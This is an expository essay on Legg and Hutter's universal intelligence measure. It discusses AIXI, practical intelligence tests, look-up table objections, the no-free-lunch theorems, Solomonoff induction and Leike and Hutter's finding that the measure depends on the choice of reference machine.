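The agent with the highest score on the measure is *AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter defined some years before the measure. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains how it chooses an action. AIXI considers every program that might be running its environment and discards those that conflict with anything it has observed. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. Then it looks ahead through all possible actions and their consequences to the end of its life, takes the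 weighted average of the total reward over the programs, and chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose that two rounds remain and that two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program is true, going left pays 5 cents and going right pays nothing. If the longer one is true, going left pays nothing and going right pays 10 cents. Either move will reveal which program is true, so AIXI will choose correctly in the last round. The expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 cents for going left now and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 cents for going right, so AIXI goes left. If it gets nothing, it drops the shorter program and goes right in the last round.

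AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. The theorems about what AIXI achieves are more informative. Hutter reports that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, wherever a general learner can do so. This excludes, for example, an environment where the first move opens one door and permanently locks another.

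Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score on this scale. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wondered whether they would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. The little evidence since then supports this doubt. Legg and Veness describe a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than *Q-learning*, a simple algorithm from 1989 that learns how much future reward to expect from each action. But the environments were networks of three to nine states with random connections, and Legg and Veness suspect that these suited algorithms better than people.

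A variant of the measure might rate people more favourably. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests measuring an environment's complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, which the program specifying the environment can consult without adding to its own length. An environment with roads and traffic lights takes a long program to specify from scratch, but presumably a much shorter one with access to an encyclopaedia, so it would gain weight. The variant would then measure something closer to world-range generality.

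### Practical tests

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, a researcher would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of these may still be running however long the researcher waits. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over rounds.

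Legg and Hutter do not consider this a fault in a definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed a rule and still passed them all. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a similar case in intelligence testing, a program whose designers exploited the fact that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as a series with a missing letter or number.

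The *C-test*, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, uses questions of this kind but assigns each a calculated complexity. It uses Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This makes the calculation possible because a program that runs for too long can't be the simplest, so the search for the simplest can end. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12, and the next letter is g, because the series alternates between a, z, y, x, which runs backwards, and a, c, e, g, which moves forward two letters at a time. Every item has one explanation that is much simpler than its rivals, which makes the choice of reference machine less important.

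Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This suggests that the calculated complexity is related to what IQ tests measure in people. But after the program for IQ questions did reasonably well, they concluded that the C-test could not cover the whole of intelligence either. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that test-takers only watch a series and never influence what comes next. Someone could excel at the test and still be bad at exploring or planning.

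Legg and Veness built a test in which agents do act. They generated programs by picking symbols at random and used each program as an environment. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs come up more often and the sample needs no further weighting. An agent's score, its *algorithmic intelligence quotient* (AIQ), is essentially its average reward over the sample. They chose BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They replaced the cap on total reward with a fixed number of rounds. They threw out programs that took more than 1,000 steps to produce a response, and ran each remaining program a second time with its rewards reversed so that a random agent would score zero.

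| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning in its simplest form |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

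In runs of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order of the table, from Random to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. All the learners did worse in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, no longer scored highest. Its score rose when it simulated more futures before each move. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at a certain point, but the margin of error was too large to be sure.

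The results show that a computable approximation of Υ can rank simple learners sensibly, but not much more, because all the agents came from one branch of AI and the test used a single language with small modifications. MC-AIXI also has some breadth by other standards. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Many of the test environments with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness, which suggests that people would find the test hard too.

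Random programs also waste testing time, because many of them produce environments where the agent's actions make no difference. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose using only environments in which the agent can always affect its future reward. They also propose adjusting the environments' complexity to the agent's performance during the test, so that a single test could suit very weak and very strong agents.

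In *SuperARC*, the latest test of this kind, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) returned to sequences. They gave language models and specialised forecasting models sequences of increasing complexity to continue or to reproduce with a formula or program. The models did worse as complexity rose, and newer versions of language models often did worse than older ones. On binary sequences with a hidden rule, the best forecasting model correctly predicted the last digit 70% of the time, and two others barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. The language models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison also favoured the researchers' own method of estimating complexity, since they used it both to classify the sequences and to set the standard for predicting them.

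Hernández-Orallo (2020) looked back on this line of work in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*. He thought some of the proposals had greatly influenced how researchers understand intelligence, but called their practical adoption "very limited".

### Look-up tables and efficiency

The formula scores an agent only on its behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies in an enormous table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, but it seems to have no intelligence.

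The same objection applies to universal intelligence. A finite table could come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score. A finite number of environments have nearly all the weight, and because the rewards in each add up to no more than 1, AIXI collects nearly all of its reward there in a finite number of rounds. A table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of those rounds would therefore score almost as well as AIXI, even if the machine using it acted at random afterwards. But the table would be very large. If the environment can send ten different combinations of observation and reward, covering just 20 rounds takes about 10^20 entries.

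Legg and Hutter accept the consequence, because a machine that succeeded over such a range of environments would have an amazing ability to solve problems. They "simply do not care" whether it used a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They respond in the same way to John Searle's argument that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. They reply that understanding affects Υ if it affects performance in some well-defined situation, and that otherwise they see no practical reason to worry about it.

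This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence lies in how an agent arrives at its answers. They can say that whoever compiled the table did the thinking. David Dowe proposed fixing the Turing test by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. Adding this requirement to Υ would rule out the table, but the measure would then depend on how agents work inside. The disagreement makes little difference to real machines, because none could store the table. A real agent with a very high score would need a far more compact way of finding good actions.

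Legg and Hutter's indifference to the table's size also means that Υ measures performance and not efficiency, unlike Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization". Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs so much computation that it would never act in practice. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. One kind of efficiency does count towards the score, since an agent that learns in fewer rounds usually collects more reward.

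The rat is a good reason not to divide intelligence by brain size, but speed is harder to leave out, because an agent that takes a century over each move is useless. Schaul and colleagues considered scaling an agent's reward by the resources it uses, but rejected the idea because an agent could get a high score by acting at random extremely fast. They prefer to give every agent the same amount of time and, where possible, to keep the environment running while the agent thinks. Slow thinking then reduces the agent's reward, much as it hurts a chess player whose clock is running.

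## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. If all possible problems counted equally, no agent would score higher than any other. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem, which critics often cite as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

### Searching every possible landscape

The best-known version, in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), concerns search. There is a finite set of points, such as places on a map, and a function that gives each point one of a finite number of values, such as heights. A search algorithm picks a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has found so far to pick a new one. With 100 places and ten possible heights, there are 10^100 possible functions. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged equally over all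 possible functions, any two algorithms have the same chance of finding any given series of values in their first m tries. Any score based on those values therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including one that picks points at random.

This means that someone looking for the highest place does no better by climbing hills than by descending them. Suppose a climber has found heights of 3, 4 and 5 at three neighbouring places. Of all the landscapes with those heights at those places, one in ten has a 6 at the next place along, and one in ten has a 1 there. The proportions are the same for a place at the far end of the map, so the upward slope doesn't help the climber find the summit. Nearly all of the 10^100 landscapes are a jumble of heights without any hills.

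The theorem counts only the number of different points an algorithm tries, not its computing time. It also concerns averages, and Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many others.

Equal weights are sufficient for the theorem to hold, but not necessary. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint had proved earlier. The theorem holds if and only if shuffling a function's values among its points never changes the function's probability. For example, a map of the Alps would have to be exactly as likely as a map with the same heights scattered at random.

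### A proof with eight sequences

A similar theorem applies to prediction, and a small case is easy to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules.

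Let 1 stand for a tasty bowl and 0 for a bad one. We can compare two of the rules, "repeat" and "switch", which both start by guessing 0. After that, "repeat" always guesses that the next bit will be the same as the last one, and "switch" always guesses that it will be different.

| Sequence | Correct guesses, "repeat" | Correct guesses, "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
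| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5. The bits so far determine a rule's next guess, and of the sequences that begin with those bits, half continue with 0 and half with 1. Each guess is right in half of the cases, so three guesses average 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 correct bits. The rules also have the same spread of results. Each rule gets all three bits right on one sequence, two bits right on three sequences, one bit right on three sequences, and no bits right on one sequence.

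### The case against general intelligence

In his 2017 essay, which MIRI's reply quotes, Chollet concluded from the theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems", and argued that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it can only be understood with respect to a specific problem.

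Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They describe it as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This *no best agent* claim is weaker than the theorem and, as the delivery driver example showed, compatible with generality.

Chollet's description is closer to the theorem, but the equal weights his argument relies on would rule out narrow intelligence as well. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, a specialist judges only oatmeal, by whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and the specialist has tasted six. The other two kinds could each be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. If all four are equally likely, any guess about an untasted kind has a 50% chance of being right, however much the specialist knows about the first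 six.

Specialists can succeed because the problems in their field are not spread evenly over all the logical possibilities. The same might be true of a much wider range of problems, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

According to MIRI's reply, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem "trivial" and thought that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Strauss and Balasubramanian take it far more seriously in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on Wolpert and Macready's paper. They believe that a great many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how they had got round the theorem. Both reactions are reasonable, because the theorem is easy to prove but means that anyone who recommends a learning method has to say what the method assumes.

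### What equal weights imply

Giving every possibility the same weight assumes that the past has no bearing on the future, so even a thousand heads in a row leave the next toss at 50-50. This is a strong belief, though it can look like an admission of ignorance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who have seen a blue sky for a thousand years and, under equal weighting, would have to think a green one just as likely tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weighting amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

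*Laplace's rule of succession* starts by treating every rate of heads as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it therefore puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a thousand heads and no tails, that chance is 1,001/1,002.

Laplace's rule implicitly gives each sequence a weight equal to the product of the rule's predictions along it. Three heads get 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and so do three tails. Two heads followed by a tail get 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, as does every other mixed sequence. With these weights instead of 1/8 each, "repeat" averages 1.83 correct bits and "switch" only 1.17. The extra weight on the two uniform sequences is taken from the six mixed ones, so Laplace's rule does worse on those.

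The loss is small. One way to measure it is to penalise a forecaster 1 bit for an outcome it gave a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. Over 100 tosses, a forecaster that always predicts 50-50 gets a penalty of 100 bits whatever happens. Laplace's rule gets only 6.7 bits if all the tosses are heads, and about 103 bits in its worst case, 50 heads and 50 tails. Using it therefore risks about 3 extra bits for a chance to save 93. Yudkowsky makes the same point without the numbers in MIRI's reply, saying that this may not be a free lunch but "it's not all that expensive".

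### From a fixed rule to Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky ranks coin-toss predictors by breadth, placing Laplace's rule above the fixed 73% rule and below a person who can spot patterns. *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, ranks highest.

Solomonoff induction works like AIXI without the actions. It weights programs the same way and takes a weighted average of their predictions. The next table gives each predictor's long-run loss per toss for four sources of heads and tails. The last source is the binary digits of pi, with heads for 1 and tails for 0.

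| Predictor | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 73% | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1 |
| A careful person | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0 | 1, unless the person recognises pi |
| Solomonoff induction | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

Each predictor below the 73% rule does at least as well as the one above it on all four sources, and better on at least one. Compared with always saying 50%, the narrow 73% rule does worse on three of the four sources, while the broader predictors do no worse on any of them in the long run.

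Solomonoff induction also has a guaranteed bound on its total loss, which never exceeds that of an L-bit program by more than L bits, because the program has a weight of at least 2^(−L) in the average. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a million tosses perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits, while a forecaster that always gives 50-50 odds loses a million. However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it has to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish. Yudkowsky calls it "utterly intractable".

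### What a learner has to assume

Defenders of general learning often say that the theorem is irrelevant because the world has structure. For example, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if no one specifies which type.

Wolpert and Macready had anticipated this reply. They agreed that no real class of problems has equal weights, but argued that choosing one algorithm over another is justified only if the choice reflects the particular structure of the problems. Suppose that, of the eight sequences, 010 and 101 had weights of 1/4 each and the other six had weights of 1/12 each. This world is as structured as the one Laplace's rule assumes, but "switch" now averages 1.83 correct bits and "repeat" 1.17. Someone who knows only that the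 weights are unequal has no reason to prefer either rule. Wolpert and Macready showed that averaging over all possible weightings brings back the original result.

Some definite assumption is indeed necessary. Even Solomonoff induction assumes that short programs are more likely than long ones. This assumption is very broad, but it can be wrong, and Solomonoff induction would do slightly worse than 50-50 in a universe that avoided simple patterns.

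The past success of simple patterns doesn't justify expecting them to keep working unless we already assume that the future will resemble the past. David Hume described this circular reasoning in the eighteenth century. The problem affects every method of learning from experience, including the specialist's, so it is not an objection to general intelligence in particular.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two kinds of learning method. The theorem covers methods that turn data directly into conclusions, and any such method must have a built-in bias. But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of hypotheses that the user considers plausible. Cross-validation, for example, chooses between hypotheses by testing them on data that was set aside. Such a method can be entirely general because its assumptions are supplied afresh for each problem, and theorists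 can prove that it performs well relative to any given model. But someone still has to supply the model, and if a human expert does it, much of the generality comes from the expert.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that success requires assumptions about the world, but not how narrow those assumptions have to be. A learner might need separate assumptions for playing chess, making oatmeal and predicting the weather, or one assumption might serve for all three, depending on how much structure the problems share.

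### Evidence from data and neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for shared structure in real data by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and tables of data. If the labels in a dataset were random, no program could compress them much, and no classifier of limited size could do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset. In most cases, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain list of them, even counting the size of the network.

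They then tested convolutional networks on a task for which they were badly suited. These networks are designed for images and rely on neighbouring pixels usually belonging together. The researchers turned rows of tables, covering data such as web page clicks and airline delays, into small pictures with one pixel for each column, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well on examples they had not seen. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this success, which suggests that it came from a general preference for simple solutions.

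Language models show a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even GPT-2 networks with random settings, which had not been trained on any text, tended to produce simple, repetitive strings, so part of the bias comes from the design of the networks.

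They also questioned whether a human expert has to pick a suitable method for each problem. Suppose a program tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 test examples. There is a more than 99% probability that this model's error rate on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. Choosing among a huge number of specialist models therefore requires surprisingly little data, although the calculation doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

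All this supports the view that a single broad assumption is useful for many problems, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds everywhere. People collect and label data when they expect to find a pattern, so published datasets are not a fair sample of the world's problems. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, do a fixed amount of computation for each input and fail on some simple recursive problems.

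Even an excellent general learner that prefers simple hypotheses needs reasonably varied experience. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always adopts the simplest hypothesis consistent with its data. It has to label the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If it sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest hypothesis is that the label is always 0, and it gets the other eight wrong. A random selection of examples would probably have led it to the right rule.

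The other result concerns search. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize and opening a wrong box gives no hint. This problem is simple, since about 20 bits are enough to identify the right box. But if every box is equally likely, any search strategy has to open about half a million on average. Everitt and colleagues proved that a simplicity-based prior gives such simple problems enough weight to make the average search time grow in proportion to the number of boxes. A good strategy can beat random search, but only by a constant factor. They add that the weight may be so tiny that this limit hardly matters in practice. The simplicity prior works much better in prediction, because the learner sees each answer whether or not it guessed right.

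### Spreading finite resources over unlimited tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an approach that concentrates a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. With 1,000 hours of practice, for example, a learner could practise each of ten tasks for 100 hours, but each of a million for only 3.6 seconds. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although they present it as another way of stating it. The theorem ignores how much computation an approach uses and would hold even if energy were unlimited.

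The arithmetic is right if every task needs its own practice, but often a task doesn't. A child who learns to add can do any of infinitely many sums without practising each one, and Laplace's rule handles every possible rate of heads with two counts. Beth took time to learn map-reading, but she didn't have to relearn it for each town. A general agent can also wait until it meets a task before learning the details.

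Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure. But unrelated tasks can compete for space in a network, so that learning one makes the system worse at another. This is called *negative transfer*. They point out that some large models deal with it by sending different inputs to different specialised parts. They also cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict those shapes as well as a specialist, unless it had specialised parts.

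This is a good argument for specialised parts, and for expecting specialists to win when resources are equal, but it's a weaker one against general intelligence. A generalist can be second best at everything and still be general, and a system with many specialised parts may be general as a whole. A generalist also doesn't need to have every skill itself if it can build specialists that do. The people who built AlphaFold couldn't predict the shapes of proteins nearly as well as their program does, but they knew how to build it.

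Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning can become intractable in the worst case, which is a better reason to doubt unlimited generality. An agent can exploit regularities to avoid the worst cases if it only has to handle certain kinds of environment, but not if it has to handle every kind. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's definition is "not feasible" because no finite system could perform strongly over such a vast set of tasks. However, a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top, and the definition doesn't require an agent to do well everywhere before it counts as intelligent at all.

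Legg and Hutter allow that a more general no-free-lunch theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, though they knew of none. They say such a limit would suggest that their definition is perhaps too broad, and that if people scored above it, this would prove that something in human beings is not computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues' alternative is itself very broad. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They think this is feasible because it excludes useless tasks and requires only the ability to learn the rest. Their resource argument therefore counts against strong performance on every computable task, but not against the world-range generality that Yudkowsky defends.

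## Does the formal measure depend on arbitrary choices?

Universal intelligence weights environments by program length, which depends on the reference machine. Switching to another machine can reverse a ranking of agents.

In the toy comparison between a specialist and a generalist, the generalist won easily when the three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 6. Suppose another machine has a built-in command for environment C, where the specialist excels, but needs a longer program for environment A. The complexities might then be 6, 4 and 1:

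| Environment | Complexity on the new machine | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The specialist now scores about twice as much as the generalist, although both behave exactly as before.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Switching between two universal computers can change an object's complexity only by a limited amount. A universal computer can run another computer's programs if it first reads a translator, a program that describes how the other computer works. If the translator is 5 bits long, an object's complexity on the first computer is at most 5 bits greater than on the second. This result is the *invariance theorem*. 5-bit translators in both directions would allow the change in the table.

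The choice of universal machine hardly matters for prediction. Program length limits Solomonoff induction's total loss, so an unlucky choice adds at most the length of a program that translates from one machine to another. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the added loss over a million coin tosses averages at most a thousandth of a bit per toss.

AIXI has no such protection against a badly chosen prior, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A predictor sees the right answer even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get evidence against a mistaken belief about an action it hasn't tried.

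The score Υ depends more directly on arbitrary choices. A predictor's loss accumulates over time, so a fixed number of extra bits eventually becomes negligible by comparison. But an environment's weight in the sum stays fixed over time, so five extra bits in its description make that weight 32 times smaller.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main example uses a threat to hold the agent to a policy. This can be any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. The example describes a world that behaves as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". A suitably designed machine gives this world, say, 99% of the weight and leaves 1% for the ordinary prior. The new prior still counts as universal because every computable environment still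 has some weight.

Suppose AIXI expects a value of 0.3 from obeying, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it disobeys, it has a 99% chance of getting nothing and a 1% chance of getting at most 1, for an expected value of at most 0.01, so it obeys. The odds stay at 99 to 1 for as long as it obeys, because its observations are the same whether or not the threat is real. AIXI will disobey only if the expected value of obedience falls to about 0.01, and a designer can lower this threshold at will by giving the threat more weight.

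Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior* because it makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy. That policy could be one that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI could stay for ever at any machine that pays out now and then, learning how often that machine pays but nothing about the others.

### From the bottom of the scale to the top

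AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Under any version of the measure, some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum, for example by memorising actions that earn little reward. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow such a policy, so AIXI can score that low too.

The measure can also be rigged through the weight it gives each environment. Suppose ordinary AIXI's first move is left, and 99% of the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward forever after that move and the maximum reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99, however foolishly it acts afterwards. An agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes if the measure uses a dogmatic prior, which heavily weights an environment where doing anything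 leads to zero reward forever.

For agents with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter even found a prior based on program lengths under which every policy still gets the same score, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The machine that runs the programs uses the opening bits of each one to scramble the agent's actions. If the agent lives for one round, the first bit decides whether the environment receives the button the agent pressed or the other one. Both values are equally likely, so the agent's choice makes no difference. A life of 100 rounds takes 100 such bits.

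Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property had seemed to distinguish AIXI regardless of the choice of machine. Suppose a rival outdoes some agent in one environment. The two must at some point have acted differently after the same history. A program can serve as a second environment that replays that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the first agent's action follows and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it is not at least as good everywhere. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random.

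The same construction means that no comparison between agents holds on every machine. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, one machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment that favours the first agent, and another machine can do the same for the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

### The search for a natural machine

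These machines seem absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. A machine with a 99% threat needs only a 7-bit translator to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the size of the threat and the policy. A limit on its length would rule out complicated policies, but a machine that enforces "do nothing" could still be accepted because that policy takes very few bits to describe. Someone also has to choose the standard machine, and that choice is arbitrary too.

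Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a standard machine. He considers a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary machine can print only with a program of about a million bits. A bad machine prints that string when its input is the single bit 0, and when the input begins with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine can therefore imitate the ordinary one by adding one bit to the program, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the bad one.

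Müller hoped that unnatural computers would generally be hard for other computers to imitate. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer, so that it imitates one computer after another in a random walk. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value in the long run, those shares could serve as natural weights, and unnatural computers would get very small ones.

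Müller then proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal computers. In some endless chains of computers, each one almost always leads to the next, and the chance of leaving shrinks so fast that the walk may never return. He compares this to a computer virus. Shares do exist for some limited families of computers, but someone has to choose the family.

Müller concluded that every attempt of this kind must fail. Two people describing the same box of gas as a string of bits might order the information differently, one listing the particles' positions first and the other their velocities. Switching between the two descriptions relabels the strings, and any computable relabelling turns one set of candidate machines into another that we have as much reason to call natural. The argument is convincing against criteria that use only mathematics, but it leaves open whether facts about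 the world could give us reason to prefer one machine over another.

### What contrived machines prove

Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare prices in two countries. The result depends on the basket of goods they choose, and a basket that is almost all saffron could reverse it. Price comparisons are still meaningful because statisticians can survey households to find out what people actually buy. Similarly, a reference machine designed to make AIXI perform badly doesn't prove that ordinary programming languages would give conflicting results for ordinary agents. But researchers have no comparable data for choosing a reference machine.

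The invariance theorem guarantees little about how agents rank when the language changes. If the translators between two languages are c bits long in both directions, switching languages can raise or lower an agent's score by a factor of up to 2^c. Two agents are certain to keep their order only if one scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as the other. For 5-bit translators the required factor is 1,024, and for translators of thousands of bits no real pair of agents would meet it.

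Ordinary programming languages may still give similar results in practice. Checking this would require testing the same agents in several unrelated languages, and Legg and Veness used only one. Until then, "entirely subjective" correctly describes what the mathematics guarantees, but it may be too harsh for the comparisons people would actually make.

### Adding exploration

Another option is to change the agent instead of the machine. A dogmatic prior works because AIXI never tries the forbidden action, so an agent that explores more should escape. Leike proved this for *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. If a threat has 99% of the weight, about one pick in a hundred will be an environment without it. The agent therefore disobeys eventually, and if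 nothing terrible happens, it stops believing the threat. Its expected future value approaches that of the best policy in any computable environment, whatever the prior.

AIXI doesn't achieve this even with a sensible prior. Leike cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that such an agent eventually finds its strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any better option that appears later.

Exploration is risky because some threats are real. An agent that has to try everything will take actions that trap it permanently, though an agent that avoids such risks may miss a large reward. Once the agent is trapped, all its actions are equally bad, so the standard counts it as optimal. Leike therefore advises taking this kind of optimality "with a grain of salt".

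More exploration also doesn't remove Υ's need for a prior to weight the environments. Eventual success can't replace Υ as a scale of intelligence, because it is a pass-or-fail standard that an agent can meet after any finite delay, even a million wasted years.

### Why favour simple environments?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they might not agree that simple environments deserve more weight. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but reject their use of Occam's razor to justify this weighting. They object that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that simplicity and complexity exist side by side, since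 elementary particles combine into galaxies and individual people into nations.

Kolmogorov complexity answers part of this objection. Once someone has chosen a machine, it defines simplicity exactly, and it counts an intricate thing as simple if a short program can produce it. The galaxies are therefore weak evidence against the world being simple in this sense. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real datasets are highly compressible is some evidence for it, although people had chosen those datasets.

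Dominitz and Manski are more convincing when they distinguish a useful preference from a true belief. They cite work by Tom Sterkenburg, who defends Occam's razor in machine learning without assuming that the truth is simple. A preference for simple hypotheses can help a learner generalise from limited data, but that is no reason to think that nature produces simple environments more often than complex ones.

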